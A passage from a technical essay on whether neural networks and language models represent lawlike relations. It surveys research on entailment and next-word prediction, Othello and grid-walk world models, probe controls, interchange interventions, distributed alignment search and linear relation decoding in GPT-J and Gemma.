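where *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*. Suppose the two sentences about John's cats are the only ones in the language, half of the speakers believe he has one cat, and the other half believe he has two. Anyone who says "at least two" believes both sentences, so she is equally likely to continue with either, and both two-sentence texts have a probability of 0.125. After "at least one", however, many speakers could repeat themselves but could not truthfully say "at least two". The probability of "at least one" twice is 0.625, while "at least one" followed by "at least two" has a probability of only 0.125.

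Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also considered Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to tell the listener something new without using too many words. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end)

where *p*(*x*, end) is the probability of a text that consists of *x* and nothing else. The right side compares repeating *y* with stopping after *y*. Repetition tells the listener nothing, so it depends only on how much effort *y* takes. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is just as uninformative after *x*, and the two sides are equal.

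The theorem assumes a language model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Estimating them by counting works only for very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues calculate that four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much. A real model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen, accurately enough to show whether two ratios are equal.

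Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* A test similar to the theoretical one detected entailment well above chance across many datasets and models, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. They traced the discrepancy to the theory's assumption that people avoid redundancy. People often write things that follow from what they have just written, for instance when they explain or summarize. So the models' probabilities contain information about entailment, but the original proof doesn't explain how that information arises.

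Even a perfect version of the test would not separate laws from accidents. As in Sellars's account, entailment depends on which worlds count as possible, and the test takes those worlds from what speakers believe. If a few speakers think that copper melts at 900 °C, "this is copper" doesn't entail "this melts at 1,084 °C". And if every speaker believes that all the coins in a certain pocket are copper, the test treats "this coin is in that pocket" as entailing "this coin is copper", even though the connection is accidental.

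### Othello boards and legal moves

Experiments with games show what predictors learn in cases where no theorem establishes what they must learn. In Othello, two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's pieces that they enclose. As Richens and Everitt recount, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer in 2022 to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Although the network never received the board as input, its activations encoded the board's state, and Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe could recover it. When the researchers edited this encoding, the network's predictions changed to match the new board, even for boards outside the training data.

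Many people took this as evidence that learning to predict sequences leads to a world model. In 2024 another group reported that an Othello network uses a "bag of heuristics", similar to the rough rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models doing arithmetic. The two findings are compatible, because many rough rules may together produce a fairly accurate representation of the board.

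Vafa and colleagues, whose orbit predictor failed to apply Newton's law to new tasks, also trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. The networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time or more. The researchers then used their inductive bias probe to test whether, on new tasks, the networks treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. The probe gives a separate score for each, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

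The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. For distinguishing different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. In the other four kinds of network, training on Othello raised the score for identical boards but lowered the score for different ones. We would expect this pattern if the networks learned to treat some different boards as the same.

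Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, even though such boards can differ in many pieces. On new tasks, the networks' answers were more similar for two boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different legal moves, and this difference was statistically significant for every network. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

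They also tried a much simpler world, in which a token on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. Only moves off either end are illegal. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal. But the networks' scores on the probe fell as the number of positions grew from two to five, and the transformer consistently did worst.

The transformer may have done worst because it can look back at all the earlier moves each time it makes a prediction, so it may need to work out only whether the token is at an end now. The other networks read one move at a time and keep a summary, which has to distinguish the second position from the third. The same moves are legal at both, but two steps to the left are possible only from the third.

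### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies another simple world and finds that transformers can also keep track of more than the next step requires. The researchers trained small transformers on random walks across a square grid. Each walker takes 20 steps up, down, left or right and has to finish at a fixed point. In one version it returns to its starting point, in another it ends at either of two points, and in a third it has to avoid obstacles. The networks saw only the first eight steps of each walk.

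A walker's future depends on where it is and how many steps it has taken, but not on the order of those steps. There are 16,384 possible sequences of seven steps, but without obstacles they lead to only 64 positions. A network that keeps the position and step count can therefore discard the rest of the walk's history without losing any accuracy.

The transformers did this in their first attention block, the part of a layer that combines information from earlier tokens. The block represented each step as a direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down, and averaged all the steps so far. This average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. Together with a measure of time, it accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at that point. This computation is a tacit rule in the sense used earlier, because the same mechanism finds the position for every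 walk.

Transformers trained on different versions had nearly the same representation at this stage. The similarity between the well-trained networks was 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later parts of each network turned this shared representation into predictions for its own version, and the similarity fell sharply, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43.

The version with obstacles includes three positions where the walker's next step has the same probabilities but its later steps have different ones. The transformers still kept these positions apart, whereas Vafa and colleagues' networks tended to merge Othello boards with the same legal moves. Part of the explanation may be that averaging steps is easy for a transformer, while working out an Othello board requires tracking every piece that has changed colour. The studies also differ in that the grid study measured what the activations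 contain, while Vafa and colleagues measured how networks generalise on a new task. A grid network might merge the three positions too if researchers gave it a new task.

Accurate prediction didn't require this kind of map. In the same study, 60 recurrent networks, which read one step at a time, predicted the walks equally well. Linear probes could recover position and time from their activations, but these variables were mixed with other information and didn't form a separate stage. The transformers' map therefore depends on their architecture as well as on the task.

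*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports no tests outside the training conditions. A simple test would be to continue the walks beyond eight steps. A walker's displacement follows the same rule after a hundred steps as after seven, and averaging the steps would still give the right position, but the networks' measure of time may not extend that far.

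## What do probes show, and what must interventions add?

Many claims about what a network represents begin with a successful probe, like the ones that recovered a walker's position on the grid. But the probe may have computed the quantity itself, so researchers use controls to rule that out. The network may also contain the quantity without using it, which researchers rule out with interventions.

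### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A linear probe, ŷ = **w** · **h** + *b*, can have thousands of weights, so it may learn the answers to its training examples even if the network never learned them. The risk is greater with nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks.

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed checking probes with control tasks, in which the researcher trains a probe on the same activations but with random labels. In a study of parts of speech, every "copper" might get the label 17 and every "melts" the label 4. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a linear probe that identified parts of speech in the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. Probes of similar capacity also did well on random labels, so we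 can learn little about BERT from the 97% alone.

A powerful probe can also find information that a network doesn't use. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) trained a small transformer on two tasks that took the same three input numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One task depended only on the remainders of *a* divided by 29 and *b* divided by 31. The other depended on *a* and on the remainder of *c* divided by 23. Linear probes recovered only the remainders that the current task required. Nonlinear probes also recovered the remainder that the task didn't require, presumably because the activation still held traces of the input and the probe could do the division itself.

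Random labels may be harder or easier to learn than the real ones, which makes the comparison unfair. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a control of equal difficulty. They trained a language model on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid, along with the grid before and after each program. They then tested whether a probe could recover the robot's situation at intermediate steps. In the control, the probe had to recover what the situation would have been if "turn right" meant turning left, "turn left" meant moving forward and "move" meant turning right. A probe that ran the programs itself would do equally well on both versions. Any advantage on the real version must come from the language model, which had learned only the real meanings.

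The probes did score higher than they did on the control. The training programs were 6 to 10 steps long. For those steps, the largest probe was right about 51% of the time, some 15 percentage points better than on the control. For earlier and later steps, it was right about 58% of the time, but only 7 points better than on the control. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores would have wrongly concluded that the model represented the earlier and later steps better.

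The same kind of control would work for melting points. A researcher could give each metal another metal's melting point and see whether a probe learned the false values as easily as the true ones.

### The energy of a pendulum

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a quantity can be decoded. According to Joshi and colleagues, earlier work on language models found no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property and how much the model's task depends on it.

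Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, give a clear example. The state of a frictionless pendulum consists of its angle θ and its angular speed ω. In suitable units, its energy is

*E* = ½ω² − *g* cos θ

where *g* is the strength of gravity. The energy stays the same throughout the swing, so every correct prediction obeys the law of conservation of energy. Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict the pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00.

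They then changed the energy inside the network. Let *s* be the pendulum's current state, *s*′ a different "donor" state, and **û** the probe's direction **w** scaled to length 1. The new activation is

**h**′ = **h**(*s*) + **û** [**û** · **h**(*s*′) − **û** · **h**(*s*)]

The bracket is the difference between the two activations along the energy direction. If the current activation has the value 2 along this direction and the donor activation has 5, the formula moves the current activation 3 units along **û** and leaves its components perpendicular to **û** unchanged. The network then completes its prediction from **h**′.

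Liao and Cao repeated this for many pairs of states. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, so the network's predictions did not follow the energy they had inserted.

Liao and Cao ran two controls, one using a direction from a probe trained on shuffled energies and the other using a random direction. Neither produced a correlation, and swapping along the energy direction affected the prediction even less than swapping along a random one. They also found no effect when they swapped 5 or 16 directions at once, which makes it less likely that the single swap had little effect only because the network stores several copies of the energy.

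The network apparently doesn't need to compute energy. The angle and speed are enough to determine the next state, and if a network predicts them correctly, its predictions will conserve energy.

Next, Liao and Cao froze the network and trained a small extra network, called a head, to predict the pendulum's turning point from the same activations. The turning point is the largest angle the pendulum reaches, and it depends only on energy. This time, when they swapped the energy, the predicted turning point changed with it, with a correlation of +0.97.

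The same contrast appeared in other systems. For a planet in orbit, a probe recovered energy with an R² of 0.80, but the correlation with the predicted next state was −0.02. For Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that another group had trained to simulate fluids, the probe's R² for kinetic energy was 0.92 and the correlation was +0.06. An orbit predictor could likewise make its predictions without using the force that a frozen probe recovered from it.

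### Is this result trivial?

One could object that Liao and Cao's experimental setup determined their result. They gave the network everything it needed to predict the next state, which made energy redundant, and energy mattered only when they asked for something that depends on it.

They reply that the activations, the probe and the swap were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the objective. This is true, but the head was new, and some algebra shows that its result was nearly guaranteed. If we put **h**′ into the probe's own formula, we get

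**w** · **h**′ + *b* = **w** · **h**(*s*′) + *b*

which is exactly the energy that the probe reads from the donor. Any head that reads energy in roughly the same way as the probe will therefore follow the donor too. The +0.97 shows that the activations contain energy in a usable form, but the original network still doesn't use it. A more conservative estimate of the same effect was only +0.17, though still clearly above zero.

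Liao and Cao also reply that they can predict when a swap will affect the next state. Total momentum, for instance, is a weighted sum of the velocities that a network predicts, so swapping momentum changes the output for purely algebraic reasons. When they replaced this output with a nonlinear function of momentum, the reported correlation went from −1.02 to +0.60. The first figure must be a mistake, since no correlation can be below −1. A network trained to output a function of momentum has to use momentum, so this reply doesn't remove the suspicion that the result is trivial.

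Liao and Cao have better evidence from twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. Probes recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. Outside the training conditions, six of the models had an accuracy of 0.14 and the other six were always right. For each model, Liao and Cao calculated a "deployment gap", the correlation for a target that depends on the quantity minus the correlation for the model's own prediction. The gap was about −0.13 for the models that failed and +0.66 for those that succeeded.

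Across the twelve models, the gap correlated at +0.97 with accuracy outside the training conditions. Because the models fall into two groups, this figure mostly reflects the difference between the groups and doesn't show that the gap could rank models within a group. But the gap did separate the groups, which the probes did not do and a trivial measure would not have done. This matters for lawlike relations because a relation that a network contains but doesn't use will not help it when circumstances change.

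### Testing for a sum inside a network

Swapping one quantity can show that the output depends on it, but a claim about a relation also concerns how several quantities combine. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for testing such claims. The researcher writes a simple causal model of how the network might solve its task and matches each variable in the model to a part of the network. If changing any of these parts always has the same effect as changing the matching variable, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

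Suppose a network adds three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 0 to 9. It might first compute *S* = *x* + *y* and then add *z*. To test this, a researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). If the network does work this way, *S* is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the base's *S* with the source's, while keeping the base's *z*, should then give 9 + 3 = 12.

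The researcher now does the same to the network. She records the activation at the place that supposedly holds *S* while the network processes (4, 5, 6). She then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the recorded activation at that place, which is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now output 12 instead of 6.

An output of 12 would not settle the matter. Each number in the source is 3 larger than the matching number in the base, so swapping the sum of *any* two numbers would give 12. A different source, such as (4, 0, 9), tells these hypotheses apart:

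| What the replaced activation contributes | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 7 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 10 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 13 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |

For a full causal abstraction, the network has to match the simple model for every pair of base and source inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

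This test can also reveal information that a probe can recover but the network doesn't use. A probe might recover *z* from the activation that holds *S* because *z* was among the inputs. But if the output after the swap is 12 rather than 15, the network isn't using that copy of *z*.

But no number of successful swaps would prove that this part of the network holds a sum, because it might hold *x* and *y* separately for a later layer to add. Swapping both numbers at once has the same effect as swapping their sum. To rule this out, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of the activation that carries *x* alone, in which case swapping only that part would give 9.

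Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". They compared the networks with a causal model that computes the logical relation phrase by phrase. A network based on BERT scored 88% on a difficult test and partly matched the causal model. An older kind of network scored 46% and showed no sign of matching it.

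### Finding a variable spread across neurons

The example of the three numbers assumed that the sum has a set of neurons to itself. In practice, one neuron often contributes to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

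*h*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20°

*h*₂ = *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, and it is always right. Suppose a researcher guesses that *h*₁ stands for the first input. She takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If her guess is right, replacing *h*₁ with its value from the source, 0.60, should have the same effect as changing the first input from 0 to 1, which makes the answer "true". But the total is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

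The guess fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) back by 20°, she recovers *x*₁ and *x*₂. If she then swaps *x*₁ and undoes the rotation, the network answers "true". Both inputs were present, but in directions that don't line up with either neuron.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It rotates the base and source activations with a matrix **R**, copies some of the coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish:

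**h**′ = **R**⁻¹ swap(**R** **h**(base), **R** **h**(source))

The simple causal model gives the correct output for each swap. The method adjusts **R** in small steps to make the network produce these outputs more often, without changing the network's weights. The researcher then tests the finished rotation on new pairs. Liao and Cao's swap is the same operation with one coordinate, but they took their direction from a probe, while this method looks for directions that affect the output.

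Geiger and colleagues trained a network to classify whether two pairs of objects, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*), were alike, meaning that both pairs matched (*w* = *x* and *y* = *z*) or neither did. Using distributed alignment search, they found a variable for each equality, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They could not break these variables down into the identities of the objects, so the network represented whether two objects were equal separately from which objects they were.

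In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence entailed another that differed by one word, as when "dog" becomes "mammal". Distributed alignment search again reached 100%, for a variable that recorded whether the first word entailed the second. But this variable did break down into two parts, one for each word. At that point the model represented the pair "dog, mammal" and not the relation between them.

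A perfect score for a relation among concepts doesn't show that a model represents the relation, because the model may represent only the related concepts. The same problem can affect interventions on property inheritance, such as inferring that robins have a property because birds do.

Lepori and colleagues point out another limitation: causal abstraction requires a complete hypothesis about how the inputs lead to the output. Such a hypothesis is easy to write for addition, but nobody can write one for language as a whole. Their method, circuit probing, requires a hypothesis about only one variable. It searches for a small set of neurons whose combined output varies with the value of that variable, then ablates them. In the network with two tasks, ablating the neurons for the remainder used in both tasks ruined performance on both, while ablating the neurons for a remainder used in only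 one ruined performance on that task but left some performance on the other intact. This is close to Evans's test of loss, in which the pattern of failures shows what the answers had in common.

### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation may miss a variable that a network encodes in a more complicated way, so researchers have considered other mappings. For instance, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search with any learnable mapping that can be reversed.

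*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this freedom can make the method meaningless. With no limit on the mapping's complexity, and under a few more assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons, arranged in layers that fit the order of the algorithm's steps.

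The network that adds three numbers shows roughly how this works. Suppose it computes *y* + *z* first and never computes *x* + *y*. Each input has its own activation, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activation, calculate that *x* + *y* is 3 and put the 3 in its own coordinate. When the researcher replaces the 3 with a 9, the mapping only has to turn the result back into some activation that makes the network output 12. The mapping has then done the addition that the researcher attributes to the network.

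Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the models should complete with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly even before training, when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping achieved nearly perfect accuracy before and after that point.

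Restricting the mapping to rotations, or to linear mappings more generally, makes the test informative again, because a rotation can isolate a variable that is already present but can't compute much itself. In the same experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose at about the same time as the model's accuracy.

One reason to expect networks to store variables in this form is that a layer typically begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily read a variable that has its own set of directions. It can't directly read a variable that takes eight extra layers to extract. The restriction is also less severe than it sounds, because a variable's values don't have to lie along a line. In the network that learned clock addition, for example, the numbers lie on circles, and a rotation can isolate the plane of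 each circle.

Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear mappings because of their results, but can't justify this formally. They also cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. In their experiments, linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task. They recommend deciding case by case which kind of mapping to use.

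Two further checks don't depend on how a network stores its variables. The first, a counterpart to the control tasks for probes, is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If the mapping does just as well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of anything that network learned. The second is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the nonlinear mapping failed on the new names. A mapping that had found a variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names.

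Even a mapping that passes these checks may not identify a unique algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that several algorithms can match the same network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. Two algorithms may agree on all the swaps a researcher tried but disagree on others, like the sums in the table that all gave 12.

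### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

An associational claim is about which things tend to occur together. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal.

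An interventional claim is about what happens when a researcher changes something. If replacing an activation makes the model refuse more often, this intervention affects refusal for the kinds of prompt tested. It doesn't follow that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the model would stop refusing without it. Joshi and colleagues classify both interchange interventions and distributed alignment search as interventional.

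A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as whether a language model that complied with a certain harmful request would have refused it if one activation had been different. According to Joshi and colleagues, answering this requires a model of how all the relevant variables interact and of what stays fixed when one of them changes.

A review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Researchers often wrote that a model "encodes" something when they had only probed for it, or described a circuit as "the" circuit for a behaviour. The proportion is only a rough estimate, because language models did most of the classifying and the results depend on how one reads words like "encodes".

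A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a different drug on the same day. If the network involves no randomness, or the researcher repeats the same random choices, the result is what would have happened had that activation been different. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about individual activations. Nayebi's distinction between knowing the effects of actions and knowing what would have happened to an individual also disappears in such a system, because the researcher can rerun the same case.

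Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To tell whether the model would have refused if it had "recognised the request as harmful", we need to know which change to the activation counts as recognising harm and nothing else. We can't find that out by rerunning the network, because a direction that makes the model refuse may also make it rude or less talkative.

### What evidence for a lawlike relation would look like

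Claims that a language model represents lawlike relations involve two kinds of counterfactual. One kind is about the network, such as "its answer would have been different if this activation had been different." *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats a network's causal structure in terms of which of these counterfactuals are true. The other kind is about the world, such as "this silver coin would have melted at 1,084 °C if it had been copper." To show that a model represents a lawlike relation, researchers have to use counterfactuals about the network as evidence of how it handles counterfactuals about the world.

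Suppose a model answers questions about the melting points of metal objects. If a probe recovers 1,084 °C from the model's activations on "The pan is copper", and does much better than on a control task, the information is present in those activations. In an interchange intervention, a researcher could replace the part of the activation that supposedly represents the pan's metal with the matching part from "The spoon is silver". If the model's answer changes to silver's melting point, 962 °C, the answer depends on that part.

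A model with a separate entry for every combination of object and metal could also pass this test. If the same directions also worked for wires and statues, and for objects the researcher didn't use to find those directions, that would be evidence for a tacit rule. To locate the relation, she would also have to find where the model connects copper to its melting point, and check that she hasn't just found a place that holds the word "copper", as happened with "dog" and "mammal".

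An accidental generalisation could still pass all of this. If a text says that every coin in my pocket is copper and every coin in my drawer is silver, swapping "pocket" for "drawer" should change a model's answer about a coin's metal just as reliably. Laws and accidental generalisations differ in the range of counterfactual circumstances under which they hold, so the hypothesised causal model has to include those circumstances as variables. It should predict that the copper pan's melting point would stay the same in another room but change under enormous pressure. It should also predict that a silver coin would still be silver if moved to the pocket.

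The researcher would then have to intervene on the network's representations of these circumstances and check whether its answers change, or stay the same, as the causal model predicts. But the causal model can include only circumstances that someone has thought of. When a relation has as many defeaters as the one between striking a match and its lighting, even perfect interchange accuracy would establish robustness only within the circumstances tested.

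## How do language models store relations between everyday concepts?

To test whether a model has a rule about copper's melting point, a researcher first has to find the step where the model goes from "copper" to 1,084 °C. Most research on this kind of step has used simpler relations, such as that between a country and its capital. A model could store France with Paris, Japan with Tokyo and Peru with Lima as separate pairs, or it could have one mechanism that maps any country to its capital.

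### One map for many facts

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such mechanisms in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. When GPT-J processes "Miles Davis plays the", the activation at the end of the name gradually accumulates information about the musician, such as his instrument and birthplace. The later layers then have to select the instrument from this information to predict "trumpet".

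Those layers perform a complicated nonlinear calculation, but Hernandez and colleagues could often replace it with a single linear map:

**o** ≈ β**Ws** + **b**

Here **s** is the subject's activation in a middle layer, and **o** is the activation in the last layer, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The matrix **W** and the vector **b** belong to the relation "plays the instrument", so they are the same for Miles Davis as for the tuba player Carol Jantsch. The number β corrects for **W** being too small and is the same for all relations.

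To build this map, the researchers took eight examples of a relation, calculated how a tiny change in each subject's activation would change the final activation, and averaged the results. They did not fit the map to the right answers, as they would have fitted a probe, so it can't have memorised the answers for subjects outside those eight.

They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, from the instruments musicians play to the colours of fruit. They counted only the facts that GPT-J got right by itself, and checked whether the map predicted the same first token as GPT-J for new subjects. It did so for most subjects in 48% of the relations. Other relations fit poorly. For example, no linear map from companies to their chief executives agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the heads of 69 companies. There may be too many possible names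 for the model to encode them linearly in one layer.

If the map describes what GPT-J actually does, running it backwards should show how to change the subject to get a different answer:

Δ**s** = **W**⁻¹(**o**′ − **o**)

To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, for example, a researcher adds Δ**s** to Davis's activation and lets the model continue. Here **o** is the final activation for "trumpet" and **o**′ is the one for "guitar", taken from a prompt about Cat Stevens. Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse because the exact one is unstable. In the relations they compared in detail, such edits worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with the other subject's. Inserting the activation for the answer did not have the same effect, so the edit does more than supply the answer "guitar". For many relations, then, the model causally uses the information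 that the map extracts.

This still falls well short of a law about capitals or instruments. Hernandez and colleagues had not used the new subjects to build the maps, but GPT-J had read about them in training. No one could infer from other facts about Peru that its capital is Lima, so a model has to store that fact. The maps also did much worse when the researchers applied them to the subjects' initial vectors, before the early layers had added any information. GPT-J seems to look up facts about each subject in its early layers and then use a shared mechanism to read out the one the sentence calls for. That mechanism is a tacit rule for retrieving facts, and it could not supply the capital of a country that GPT-J had never encountered.

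Stored facts can remain available in a model even when the prompt contradicts them. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let it complete the sentence a third time. Over nearly 12,000 such prompts, it gave the true answer only 2% of the time. But when they applied the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject, such as England, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. Reasoning about what would follow if Oslo were England's capital requires keeping that supposition separate from the facts. GPT-J often had both available, although repeating a false sentence is much easier than working out its consequences.

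### Different relations, the same map

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether each relation has its own map by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. If the maps were specific to their relations, this should have produced nonsense.

Many of the maps were interchangeable. One map, from occupations to the gender people stereotypically associate with them, also worked for university degrees and character traits. It did better on character traits than the map built for them. When the researchers expanded the set to 79 relations, the maps fell into groups. The maps in one group all led to a country, whether they started from a capital city, a food or a landmark. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. The map from a word to its first letter also worked for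 superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective. The groups also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than encoding distinct relations. The distinction matters when circumstances change. If engineers rebuilt the Eiffel Tower in Spain, it would no longer be in France, but a paella cooked in France would still be a Spanish dish. A map that only gives the country associated with each doesn't distinguish location from origin. The model may still represent that difference elsewhere, since the map replaces only part of the model's calculation.

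Christ and colleagues also trained a small network to generate all 47 original maps. Together the maps contain 788 million numbers, but a network with fewer than a million could generate maps that predicted the right answers better than the originals. This compression suggests that the relations share some structure. To test whether the structure extended to other relations, the researchers trained the network on some relations and had it generate maps for others. With everyday relations, this worked only when the new relation was so close to an old one that the same map would work for both.

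In the arithmetic test, the relations were operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9". The network trained on three quarters of them, and the maps it generated for the remaining quarter gave the right answer 96% of the time. This is much better evidence of a relation that covers unseen cases, although the result may be partly due to the added network, which the researchers had trained on arithmetic. The result did depend on how GPT-J represents numbers, because the network couldn't learn even the training examples when the researchers replaced the vectors for the numbers with random ones. It makes sense that arithmetic generalises better, because "plus 7" can be worked out from "plus 6", but the heads of companies can't be worked out from the capitals of countries.

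### Categories at right angles

Everyday inferences often depend on categories. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so whatever is true of all animals is true of robins. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out how a model that represents categories as directions should represent such a hierarchy, and tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

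The prediction concerns the last step of the calculation. The model has a vector **g**(*y*) for every token *y* in its vocabulary. The probability it assigns to *y* is proportional to exp(**h** · **g**(*y*)), where **h** is the final activation.

Suppose that adding a vector **v** to the activation makes the model more likely to write about animals. If **v** stands for being an animal and nothing else, it shouldn't favour dogs over parrots. Adding **v** multiplies the odds of "dog" against "parrot" by

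exp(**v** · [**g**(dog) − **g**(parrot)])

This factor is 1 only if **v** · **g** is the same for both words. The same goes for every other pair of animals, so a bird has to be exactly as much an animal as a dog is. It follows that whatever distinguishes birds from other animals must be at right angles to the vector for animals:

**v**(animal) · [**v**(bird) − **v**(animal)] = 0

If the vector for "animal" points 3 units east, for instance, the vector for "bird" could point 3 units east and 2 units north.

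Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and found that it also picked out the remaining 30%. For nearly every noun category, the two vectors in the equation were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to 0.

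They also tested how the vectors affect the model's predictions. Moving the activation from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for many individual pairs changed by a factor of three or more. An exact representation would leave them all unchanged. The change is the same whatever text the model is reading, because it depends only on **v** and the word vectors. The intervention therefore tests how Gemma arranges its vocabulary, but does not show whether its earlier layers use the hierarchy to draw conclusions.

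### Would made-up categories pass?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles are close to inevitable. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues transformed the space so that the word vectors spread out equally in all directions, which tends to push them towards right angles with one another. Even without this transformation, two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions, the number in Gemma's activations, are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

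A small example shows how a meaningless category can pass the test. Imagine a vocabulary of six words whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Pick any three of them, call them "bleggs", and let the vector for "blegg" be their average. Its product with the vector of any one blegg is 1/3, and its product with itself is also 1/3. The difference between them is 0, exactly as the equation requires, although the category means nothing. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them. That gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0, so their version of the example fails the test, but averaging repairs it.)

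Similar patterns appeared in Gemma with categories of random objects, and even with random, untrained word vectors. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one might expect them to be opposite.

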